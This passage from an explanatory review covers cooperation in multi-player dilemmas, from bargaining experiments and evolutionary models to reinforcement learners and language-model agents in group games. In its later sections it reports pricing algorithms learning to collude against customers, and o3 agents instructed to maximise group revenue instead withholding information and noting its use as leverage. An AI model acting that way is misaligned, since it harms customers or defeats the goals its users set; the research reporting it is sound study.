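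One explanation for the smaller proposer shares is that voters refuse unequal offers even when refusing costs them money. If a proposal fails, only $20 is left, so the five players can average at most $4 each. Someone who refuses $5 should therefore expect to lose money unless they think they will do better than the others in the next round. Another explanation is that proposers offer more than they think is necessary because they do not know what each voter will accept.

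Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman's "Communication in Multilateral Bargaining" (2014) strongly supports the second explanation. When players could exchange messages before the proposal, proposers took shares in line with the model. Proposers learned from the messages how little some voters would accept, and players who feared exclusion had a reason to undercut one another. Communication mostly helps groups act together in public goods games, but here it helped the proposer get a better deal from the other players.

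Miller, Montero and Vanberg tested their theory that a better disagreement payoff helps a player under unanimity but can hurt under majority rule. Their three-player experiments supported several of the theory's predictions, but not all.

In "Group Size and Decision Rules in Legislative Bargaining" (2015), Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg compared groups of three and seven people under majority rule and unanimity. First proposals failed more often in the larger groups and under unanimity. Many players refused anything below an equal share, and proposers in larger groups asked for more relative to that share.

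A proposal is less likely to pass when more people have to accept it, even if each person's behaviour stays the same. Suppose that each player who receives an offer independently accepts it with probability 0.9. Under unanimity, a proposal passes 81 per cent of the time in a group of three and 53 per cent of the time in a group of seven. Under majority rule, a proposer who makes offers to just enough people succeeds 90 per cent of the time in the smaller group and 73 per cent in the larger one. In the group of seven, making an offer to one extra person would raise this to 95 per cent. Proposers who form larger coalitions than they need may therefore be acting out of caution as much as generosity. They cannot take this precaution under unanimity, because everyone's consent is already required.

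## Simulations: populations that evolve and programs that learn

Laboratory groups seldom play for more than an hour or two, so experiments show little about how behaviour changes in the long run. Simulations can run for millions of rounds. In an evolutionary simulation, each player has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common because players inherit or imitate them. In a learning simulation, a program adjusts its own strategy by trial and error. In both, researchers can vary the group size while keeping other settings the same.

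A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce cooperation under certain assumptions, but not that the mechanism operates in the world. A more realistic assumption may reverse the result. For example, earlier models suggested that concern for reputation could sustain large-scale cooperation, but they placed each person in only one group. In *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) let people belong to several groups and found that reputation in a smaller group can undermine reputation in a larger one.

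### Why reciprocity rarely spreads

Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, use a typical rule for how strategies spread. A player with payoff π looks at another player with payoff π′ and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))),

where β is the strength of selection. With β at 10, players copy someone who earns 0.1 more 73 per cent of the time, and someone who earns 0.7 more almost always. Occasionally a player tries a random strategy instead. If players in a large population form random groups of ten and play the public goods example once, free riders earn 0.7 more than contributors on average and soon take over.

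In "The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups" (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked whether repetition changes this. Their reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue only if enough of the others contributed in the previous round. The strictest version, like the trigger strategy, requires everyone else to contribute, so it is advantageous only if a player is likely to meet nine others who use it. The calculation is the same as for strategic uncertainty, except that the make-up of the population replaces a player's beliefs. With a discount factor of 0.9, reciprocators must make up 70 per cent of the population, and nearly all of it in much larger groups. Reciprocity can survive once it is common, but it is very unlikely to become common in large groups.

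More tolerant reciprocators need fewer partners, but free riders can exploit them. If reciprocators in the example continue as long as three others contribute, a player whose group contains exactly three other reciprocators gains by becoming the fourth, because four is the smallest profitable coalition. A fifth would earn more by free riding. Under this rule, reciprocators settle at about 14 per cent of the population when the game lasts so long that the first round hardly matters. The average payoff is then 1.03, compared with 3 under full contribution. If the game lasts fewer than about 225 rounds on average, the loss from contributing in the first round is enough to eliminate reciprocators.

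Eriksson and Lindgren (2004), in *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that this pessimistic result depends partly on how often new strategies appear. Earlier models assumed that each new strategy either took over or died out before the next arrived. But selection can be so weak near a stable population that this takes a very long time, especially in larger groups. When Eriksson and Lindgren introduced new strategies more often, more cooperative populations became stable.

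Rare reciprocators can also get started if they meet one another more often than they would by chance, as relatives do. Boyd's earlier models suggested that this hardly helps in large groups, but they treated each member's relatedness to a reciprocator as independent of the other members'. Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, point out that if two members share a strategy by descent, others in the group probably share it too. In their model, the chance that at least a fraction θ of a rare reciprocator's group are reciprocators is

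(1 − θ)^(1/R − 1),

where R is the relatedness within groups. With R at 0.1, this is 13 per cent for a fifth of the group, but one in a billion for nine tenths. Modest relatedness can therefore start cooperation that needs only a small minority, but not cooperation that needs nearly everybody.

### Zero-determinant strategies

A player may have more influence with a strategy that responds gradually. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other does. They named these strategies zero-determinant because the proof involves making a determinant equal to zero. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, extended them to any number of players. In an infinitely repeated game, a player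 who uses one guarantees that

(the others' average payoff) = s × (own payoff) + (1 − s) × l.

The player chooses the slope, s, and the baseline, l, within limits that depend on the game. To enforce the relationship, the player only needs to remember the previous round.

The simplest case, with s = 1, is proportional tit-for-tat, in which a player contributes with a probability equal to the fraction of the others who contributed in the last round. In the long run, this player contributes as often as the others do on average, and so earns their average payoff.

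An extortionate strategy has a slope between 0 and 1 and sets the baseline at the payoff from universal defection, which is 1 in the public goods example. With a slope s of 0.8, an extortioner who gets 2 leaves the others with an average of 1.8. A generous strategy sets the baseline at the payoff from full cooperation, which is 3, so a generous player with the same slope who gets 2 leaves the others with an average of 2.2. The table shows how likely each strategy is to contribute again after contributing in the last round.

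| Others who contributed | Proportional tit-for-tat | Extortionate, s = 0.8 | Generous, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | 67% | 45% | 85% |
| 3 | 33% | 29% | 69% |
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 54% |

Generosity is useful when players make mistakes, because a generous group is less likely to respond to an accidental defection. But in a large group it also protects deliberate defectors. Suppose one player always defects and the other N − 1 are generous. Let g be the amount by which each generous player falls short of the full-cooperation payoff, and d the amount by which the defector falls short of it. Each generous player enforces the relationship with the rest of the group, which contains N − 2 generous players and the defector, so

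((N − 2)g + d) / (N − 1) = s × g.

Therefore d = g × (s(N − 1) − (N − 2)). The defector loses by defecting only if this is positive, which requires

s > 1 − 1/(N − 1).

With ten players, the slope s must be above 0.89 to deter a lone defector. If s is 0.8, the defector gets 3.39, more than the 3 it would get from full cooperation, while the generous players get 2.51 each. Because s must be closer to 1 in larger groups, a strategy that deters defectors there can forgive very little.

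### Evolution by group size

In their 2015 paper, Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of 100 with five strategies: always defecting, always contributing, proportional tit-for-tat, and the extortionate and generous strategies with a slope of 0.8. They kept m times N at 2, so the marginal return m fell as the group size N grew.

In groups of four, the population went through cycles in which extortion helped cooperation begin but could not maintain it. Generous players could not invade a population of defectors, because a lone generous player earns less than the defectors. Extortioners and tit-for-tat players earn the same as the defectors around them, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once these two types were common enough, generous players did better and took over. Unconditional contributors then spread by chance, since everybody was contributing, and defectors returned to exploit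 them.

In groups of eight, the cycle stopped and only defectors and extortioners did well. Generous players were most common only in groups of fewer than six, which is close to the limit of six that the formula gives for a slope of 0.8.

Restricting a simulation to five strategies can hide others that would have succeeded, so Hilbe and colleagues ran another version in which new players could use any strategy based on the last round. Average payoffs still fell as groups grew. One strategy was to contribute only if everyone had contributed or everyone had defected in the last round. It did better than chance at every group size they tried, but became less common in larger groups.

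In these simulations, larger groups also have a lower marginal return, m. Hilbe and colleagues report that the all-or-nothing strategy remains successful as groups grow if m stays constant. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) used a faster way of calculating payoffs to compare groups of two, five and ten in *State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games*. When the total return on a contribution, m times N, was large, larger groups cooperated less, but when it was small they could cooperate more. The evolutionary models thus support the same qualification to Olson's claim as the laboratory experiments.

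Hilbe and colleagues also fixed one player's strategy and let the rest of the group adapt to it. In small groups, a player with a reciprocal strategy led the others towards cooperation. In groups of eight, the others defected if that player always contributed, and otherwise behaved much the same whatever the player did.

### What an alliance can enforce

If one player has little influence, several can adopt the same zero-determinant strategy. When k allies do so, the 2014 paper by Hilbe and colleagues shows that they enforce the same kind of relationship between their own average payoff and the outsiders', with an effective slope of

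(s(N − 1) − (k − 1)) / (N − k).

One use of this power is to fix the outsiders' average payoff by setting the effective slope to zero. These are the possibilities in the ten-player example:

| Allies | Averages they can impose on the outsiders |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | none |
| 5 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.45 to 2.55 |
| 7 or more | 1 to 3 |

Seven allies can also extort without limit, because they can hold the outsiders to the payoff from universal defection and keep any surplus. In general, the allies must make up at least a fraction (r − 1)/r of the group to do this, where r is m times N. In the example, a single extortioner's gain over universal defection can be at most 1.59 times the others' average gain.

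An alliance can use the same power to encourage cooperation by enforcing a positive slope, so that the outsiders' average payoff rises with the allies'. The outsiders as a group then do best by contributing. But the rule controls only their average, so one outsider may still gain by leaving the contributions to the rest. The theory also assumes that the allies keep to their joint strategy. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert, 2019) extends the framework to games with a finite expected number of rounds, where the first round also affects how much control a player has.

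### Letting players abstain

Other models sustain cooperation through punishment. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) argue in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that punishing can evolve where contributing cannot, because punishers lose little once free riders are rare, while contributors give up the same amount however rare free riders are.

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, found that letting players stay out of the game and take a safe income promotes cooperation, even if nobody can identify free riders or remember earlier rounds.

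Suppose random groups of ten can play a version of the public goods example or abstain. Anyone who abstains, or turns out to be the only participant, gets 2. Each participant holds one unit, and every contributed unit becomes 3, split equally among the participants. If all ten take part, m is 0.3 as before. If only two do, m is 1.5, and each gains 0.5 by contributing, whatever the other does. In a pair with one contributor, the free rider still gets more, 2.5 against 1.5. But across random pairs, free riders earn less on average than contributors, because keeping the unit earns a player 0.5 less with any given partner.

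The population therefore moves in a cycle. When most players contribute, free riding earns more than contributing, so free riders spread. Once they are common, participants get little more than 1, so abstaining, which earns 2, is better. When most players abstain, the few participants form very small groups, where contributing earns more than free riding, so contributors spread again.

Hauert and colleagues' formulas imply that contributors start to earn more than free riders when about 76 per cent of players abstain. Over the whole cycle, an average of 76 per cent abstain, 12 per cent contribute and 12 per cent free ride. Each type earns an average payoff of 2, which is more than the 1 they would get if everyone defected, but no more than they would get if there were no public good.

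Cooperation survived under several rules for imitation, and also when players interacted only with neighbours on a grid. Under one of these rules, contributors on the grid survived compulsory participation only if contributions were multiplied by at least about 3.9. When players could abstain, contributors survived whenever the multiplier was above 2. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* notes that Dirk Semmann and colleagues observed the predicted oscillations in a 2003 experiment, which is some evidence that people behave this way too.

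The model assumes that abstainers receive none of the public good and that each participant's share grows as others leave. With lower emissions, abstainers benefit too, and no one's share grows when others leave. If m stayed at 0.3 however few people took part, a contributor would lose 0.7 even in a pair, and abstaining would never bring contributors back.

### Programs that learn

Evolution replaces unsuccessful strategies with others, whereas a reinforcement learner changes its own behaviour in response to rewards. In the public goods example, a program that tries both options many times will learn to keep the unit, because keeping it returns 0.7 more. Ten programs that learn this way will end up defecting, unless they can learn to respond to one another or their designers change what they are rewarded for.

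Joel Leibo and colleagues put learning programs into more complex games in "Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" (2017). Two agents moved around a grid and had to learn cooperation and defection as patterns of behaviour, instead of choosing between two buttons. In one game, they collected apples and could zap each other to remove a competitor for a while. They learned to zap more often when apples were scarce.

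Edward Hughes and colleagues extended this approach to groups of five in "Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas" (2018). Their agents disliked unequal rewards. If agent i receives r_i, its adjusted payoff is

r_i − α × (average shortfall behind the others) − β × (average lead over the others),

where agents who are level or ahead count as zero in the first average, and those who are level or behind count as zero in the second. Because rewards in these games arrive at different times, the agents compared recent rewards over a period.

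In the ten-player example, a lone free rider gets 3.7 while the others get 2.7, a lead of 1 over each of them. An agent has no temptation to be the only defector if β, its dislike of being ahead, is at least 0.7. If one of the other nine free rides, β must be at least 0.79 for the agent to contribute, even if it doesn't mind being behind.

Aversion to being ahead and aversion to being behind helped in different games. In one, agents had to clean a river before apples would grow, and those that disliked being ahead kept cleaning. In the other, apples grew back more slowly if agents picked too many. Agents that disliked being behind fined those that overharvested, and even one such agent among the five improved the result. These experiments show that a suitable preference can be enough for cooperation, but the researchers had to build that preference into the agents.

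In "Advantage Alignment Algorithms" (2025), Juan Duque and colleagues changed how the agents learn, using a method that accounts for the other agents' learning too. An agent becomes more likely to take an action that benefits another agent if it has done well so far in their interaction. In tests that included a many-player game of harvesting a shared orchard, they reported more cooperation and better resistance to exploitation than with earlier methods. The agents keep their own goals, but the designer still has to choose a learning rule that favours reciprocity.

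### Pricing algorithms

Cooperation among sellers usually means high prices, which benefit them at their customers' expense. The folk theorem implies that patient sellers can sustain such prices, but not that learning programs will find out how. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested whether they do in "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020).

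Each simulated seller used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program could choose among 15 prices and remembered every seller's price from the previous round. For each combination of remembered prices, it kept an estimate of how much profit each of its own prices would bring in the long run. After each round it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round),

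where α is the speed of learning. At first the programs often tried random prices, and they did so less and less as they learned. They could not communicate, and nothing in their instructions mentioned collusion.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 for ordinary competition to 100 per cent for a perfect cartel. In their main setting, two programs acting as sellers reached 85 per cent. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both gradually returned to their earlier prices. The programs had learned by themselves to use the kind of limited punishment that theory recommends.

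| Sellers | Profit gain | Combinations of prices to remember |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 225 |
| 3 | 64% | 3,375 |
| 4 | 56% | 50,625 |

The fall from two sellers to four is smaller than expected from experiments with people, in which groups of four seldom keep prices high without talking. It is also hard to interpret, because each extra seller makes collusion less attractive and multiplies by 15 the number of situations a program must learn about.

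The main criticism is that the programs learned slowly and alongside others that used the same method and settings. In the main setting they took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or about a year and seven months at one a minute. Sellers could deal with the slowness by training their programs in a simulation first.

In "Robust Algorithmic Collusion" (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn trained pricing programs and then tested them outside the setting where they had learned. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices returned to competitive levels. It survived when the researchers limited the strategies the programs could learn, because the programs then adapted less closely to their training partners.

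In "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing" (2024), John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes questioned whether high prices are evidence of collusion. They studied programs that gave no weight to future profits, so the prospect of punishment could not deter them from cutting prices. Programs that learned only from the prices they charged could still end up close to monopoly prices, but those that also calculated what other prices would have earned became competitive. In "Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?" (2023), Calvano and colleagues distinguished high prices that depend on punishment from those that result from a failure to learn how to compete. Their test in which they forced a program to cut its price is therefore more informative than the profit figures, though it shows only how programs respond to the partners they trained with.

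### Coordinating with strangers

Programs that train together can fail when paired with unfamiliar partners, even when they all share the same goal. In "'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" (2020), Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer, Alex Peysakhovich and Jakob Foerster studied what they call zero-shot coordination, in which agents must succeed with partners they have never encountered.

Agents that coordinate well with their training partners can fail with new ones, as a game with ten levers illustrates. Two players score only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1 every time, but another pair may settle on a different lever. If agents from two separately trained pairs play together, they match only one time in nine and average 0.11. Five agents from separate training runs would all match only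 about once in 6,561 games.

Other-play prevents agents from relying on such private conventions. During training, it randomly relabels equivalent options, so if an agent always pulls the third lever, its partner's "third lever" could be any of the nine. The lever with the 0.9 reward has no equivalent, so both agents learn to pull it. A team reasoner would choose it for the same reason, as in the experiments by Faillo and colleagues.

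Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. The maximum score is 25. Agents scored about 24 with partners they had trained with, but averaged fewer than 3 points with agents from a separate run of the same training method. Other-play raised the average between agents from separate runs to about 15. In a small test with people who had not played with the agents before, an agent trained with other-play averaged about 16 points, compared with 9 for one trained in the usual way.

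Other-play requires designers to know which options are equivalent, and every agent's training must treat the same options as equivalent. Treutlein, Oesterheld and others showed in "A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination" (2021) that, even then, other-play can have several best solutions that do not work together. The designers then need a common rule for choosing among them, which is another coordination problem.

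## Language-model agents in group dilemmas

Unlike the learning programs in the last section, which needed many rounds to acquire habits, a language-model agent starts with habits learned from human writing and later training. It takes its goal from a prompt, the text that describes its task. Researchers can therefore study its choices in a group game from the first round. The results are harder to interpret than those of simpler programs, because changing the model or the wording of the prompt can reverse them.

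### Managing a shared resource

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built one of the first group tests, GovSim, in "Cooperate or Collapse" (2024). In its best-known version, five agents running on the same model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, then they all see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, indefinitely. If each agent takes 15, only 25 tons are left. The stock grows back to 50, and fishing at the same rate empties the lake in the second month.

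A group succeeded if its resource lasted twelve months. Most models nearly always failed, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Piatti and colleagues attributed many failures to agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. Groups lasted longer when the prompt told each agent what amount would be unsustainable if everyone took it. The idea came from moral philosophy, but the prompt also gave agents the answer to a calculation that weaker models got wrong, so it may have helped more by supplying that answer than by encouraging moral behaviour.

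Pedro Curvo and colleagues repeated some of these experiments in 2025 and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. Large models could sustain the resource with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, stronger models could lead weaker ones to behave more like them. The 54 per cent figure therefore describes the models of early 2024, many of whose failures were due to limited ability.

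### Reasoning models that free ride

An agent that calculates well has a selfish reason to protect a shared lake, since it will want to fish there next month. In a public goods game, however, calculating well can lead an agent to withhold contributions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less than ordinary language models.

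One experiment with language-model agents adapts a design that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues used with people in 2006. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions grow by 60 per cent, and its members share them equally. In one of the groups, members can then spend further tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward adds one to the recipient's payoff, and each token spent on punishment takes away three. The agents can't talk, and they get new labels every round. An agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

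| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of choices at 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
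| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identified four patterns in the models' behavior. The four ordinary models reached high contributions and sustained them. Contributions by o1-mini fell to zero. With low or medium effort, o3-mini gave roughly half its tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and o3-mini with high effort switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting.

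Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas the people in the earlier experiment did the opposite. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. These losses explain the poor result for o3-mini with high effort. Its agents contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens each without punishment, but ended up with 37, less than if they had all contributed nothing.

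In the table, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, so the results don't support a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation. However, the figures for high effort and for o1-preview come from single runs. Reasoning models also differ from ordinary models in their training. In "Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models" (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado isolated the effect of reasoning better by prompting one ordinary model, GPT-4o, to reason step by step before it chose. GPT-4o then cooperated less, so reasoning can reduce cooperation even when the training is the same.

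The difference between reasoning and ordinary models has largely disappeared among newer models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models nearly always defected in games played once, whether or not they reasoned first. Gemini 3 Flash, which they tested both ways, defected in both. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, and even it free rode about 80 per cent of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that recent ordinary models may have learned to defect because developers train them on the written reasoning of other models.

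But the prompts differed too. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points. The way to do that in a one-shot dilemma is to defect, so a model that defected there had understood the game and followed its instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal, so their agents' choices depended on whatever goal training had led the models to assume. Greater ability can therefore lead to more cooperation in a fishery and less in a public goods game. To find out whether a model will act for a group when asked to, researchers need to state that goal and remove the temptation to defect.

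### Helping when it costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies a game in which ten agents running on the same model hold different pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and can ask the others for those it lacks. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps a copy. Every agent's prompt includes an instruction to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. Agents complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds if they request everything they need, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is finished.

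An agent here gains nothing directly by refusing to help, so this is not an N-player dilemma. Several models still performed badly. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness to help from inability to do the tasks.

| Model | Normal game | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
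| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The percentages compare each group's output with the 204 tasks that full cooperation would complete. When software answered every request, o3 did almost as well as possible, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and the o3 agents had to decide whether to send information, output was only 15 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but was poor at requesting it and submitting tasks.

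The test is less clear for o3-mini, whose output fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software made its requests. If unwillingness to help had been its only problem in the normal game, automating the requests should not have lowered its output. The automatic requests probably changed how it treated the other agents, so the second column may not measure how willing it was to help in the normal game.

The agents also wrote private notes before acting. Yadav and colleagues found that 39 per cent of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. Bargaining could make sense for self-interested agents that need one another's information, but these agents had been told to maximise the group's revenue, so they had no reason to bargain. Such notes may not reveal what determined a choice, although here they fit the behaviour.

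Paying agents a tenth of a task's value for each piece they sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Instructions that spelled out when to request, send and submit doubled GPT-5-mini's output, to 77 per cent of the maximum. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped some models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 per cent.

Across the eight models, output showed no relationship to general ability as measured by public ratings, though eight is too few to rule one out. Reasoning before answering can't fully explain the differences either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer, also does it, and a correct analysis of this game favours helping. Differences in how developers trained the models are a more likely cause, but the experiment can't show which part of the training matters.

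### Groups of up to 256 programs

None of these groups had more than ten agents. Willis and colleagues reached 256 agents by prompting a model once for a strategy instead of querying it in every round. The model describes its strategy in words and then turns it into a program, which plays the 20 rounds. People can read and test the program before they use it.

Half of the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a Selfish one, using words such as "self-interested" or "opportunistic". For each of the three games described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 512 programs of each kind. Each program was given the number of other players who had cooperated in each round, but not which ones.

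Willis and colleagues ran each program through all 5,461 histories possible in a seven-round game with three other players. In the public goods game, the Selfish programs contributed 8 to 14 per cent of the time. Claude's and GPT's Collective programs contributed about two thirds of the time, but Gemini's only 39 per cent. Gemini's typical Collective program behaved most like a rule of contributing only if all three other players had just contributed, while Claude's and GPT's behaved more like a rule that required only one other contributor.

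Willis and colleagues then mixed Collective and Selfish programs written by the same model in different proportions. In the public goods game, cooperation collapsed among Claude's programs and among GPT's once the Collective share fell to around 40 per cent. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every program was Selfish, because many of its Selfish programs began by contributing. In the resource game, however, groups of 64 Collective programs by Gemini achieved only half of the possible welfare, while all-Collective groups by Claude and GPT did well at every size. Large groups could therefore cooperate if every user asked for a Collective strategy and the model wrote a suitable one.

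Users might stop asking for cooperative programs if Selfish ones earned more. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude. The users' programs played in random groups of 4 or 64, and users then tended to copy others who had earned more, as in evolutionary simulations. Welfare was measured on a scale from 0 for the lowest total payoff the game allows to 100 per cent for the highest. After 2,000 generations, it was far lower with groups of 64 than with groups of 4.

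| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The scores mean different things in different games. In the public goods game, 4 per cent means players average 1.04 per round, barely more than the 1 from universal defection. In the threshold game, a group that falls one contributor short scores 0 because all its contributions are wasted. If nobody contributes, a group of 64 scores about 24 per cent, so the score of 23 per cent is no better. In the resource game, 15 per cent means each player harvests about 10 of a possible 42 units over the 20 rounds.

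Part of the decline comes from weaker incentives to cooperate in larger groups. The marginal return in the public goods game falls as groups grow, and each player in the resource game bears a much smaller share of the damage from their own overharvesting.

Willis and colleagues point to another cause, related to how users meet. If 40 per cent of users have Collective programs, a Collective user in a group of four has a 6 per cent chance that the other three are Collective too. All-Collective groups earn well, and other users copy their members. In a group of 64, the chance that everyone else is Collective is practically zero. Nearly every large group has about the same mixture of programs, and within any mixture the programs that contribute less tend to earn more.

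Larger groups still did worse when users were more or less inclined to copy higher earners, and when each user played 16 games per generation instead of 4. But other assumptions made cooperation harder than it might be in practice. All three models were small and inexpensive, and Willis and colleagues used them with little reasoning effort. The programs could react to what happened during a game, but the models could not revise them. Because the players were anonymous, they could not reward or punish individuals, which Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory suggests is important in large groups. The models were also told that the other strategies came from independent systems with no shared norms, which discouraged reasoning as if similar programs would choose alike.

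### Contributing whatever the risk

A model may cooperate because of the incentives or regardless of them. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this with the collective-risk dilemma that Milinski and colleagues had used with people. Six players must contribute an average of 20 of their 40 units each over ten rounds, or risk losing the rest. The researchers varied this risk from zero to certainty and ran ten games at each level, each with six copies of the same model.

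| Model | Average payment at zero risk | At zero risk, told that only own payoff matters | Games that reached the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

Four of the five models paid even when the risk of loss was zero, where paying lowers a player's own payoff and benefits nobody. At every positive risk, whether 10 or 90 per cent, all except Grok paid close to the equal share of 20. Groups of people, by contrast, had reached the target more often when the risk was higher.

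Agents were told that the fund was a "climate account" and that the group must reach its target, but more neutral wording made little difference. When told that only their own payoff mattered, Claude, Gemini and Qwen paid much less at zero risk. Even with this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid clearly more when the risk was high, with payments of 20.1 at 90 per cent risk and 7.7 at 10 per cent. Extreme caution could explain paying an equal share to avoid a 10 per cent risk, but not paying when there was no risk.

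Lack of understanding does not seem to explain the pattern either. In separate questions, Huynh and colleagues asked agents whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but did not change how much they paid. A developer who tests only whether a model can identify the best choice might wrongly expect it to make that choice.

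A strategy that works among copies of one model can fail in a mixed group. Gemini's agents almost always contributed exactly 2 per round, so their groups reached the target with no surplus. Qwen's agents usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When one Qwen agent replaced one of the six Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude agents did better with a Qwen agent because they usually contributed slightly more than necessary.

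Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. Everyone in a group faces the same risk, so whoever contributes least always earns the most in that group. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if models were chosen at random. When 30 agents formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at 50 and 90 per cent risk, because agents could also copy members of more successful groups. A larger population thus helped cooperation when group size stayed the same. Willis and colleagues instead made the groups larger and kept the population the same.

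### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Changing the rules may secure cooperation more reliably than depending on a model's usual behavior. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to make cooperation worthwhile for agents that maximize only their own points. In their public goods game, three players each keep or contribute one unit, and each contributed unit gives every player 0.5 points. Each player gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if none do, but a player always gets 0.5 more by keeping the unit than by contributing it.

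One way to sustain cooperation is to repeat the game with the same players. By the formula for the trigger strategy, full contribution is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 0.5, and Tewolde and colleagues set that chance at 0.8. With reputation, players change partners every round but can see what their new partners did in recent rounds, so a player who defects now may lose the cooperation of players they have not yet met.

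A mediator is a program that acts for any player who delegates the choice to it. Everyone knows its rule in advance, for example "contribute for all three players if all three delegate, and otherwise keep the unit for those who did". If the other two delegate, a player gets 1.5 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. If somebody else refuses, the mediator keeps the player's unit, so delegating gives the same payoff as keeping it oneself. This resembles the program equilibrium described earlier, except that players share one program and don't need to read one another's code.

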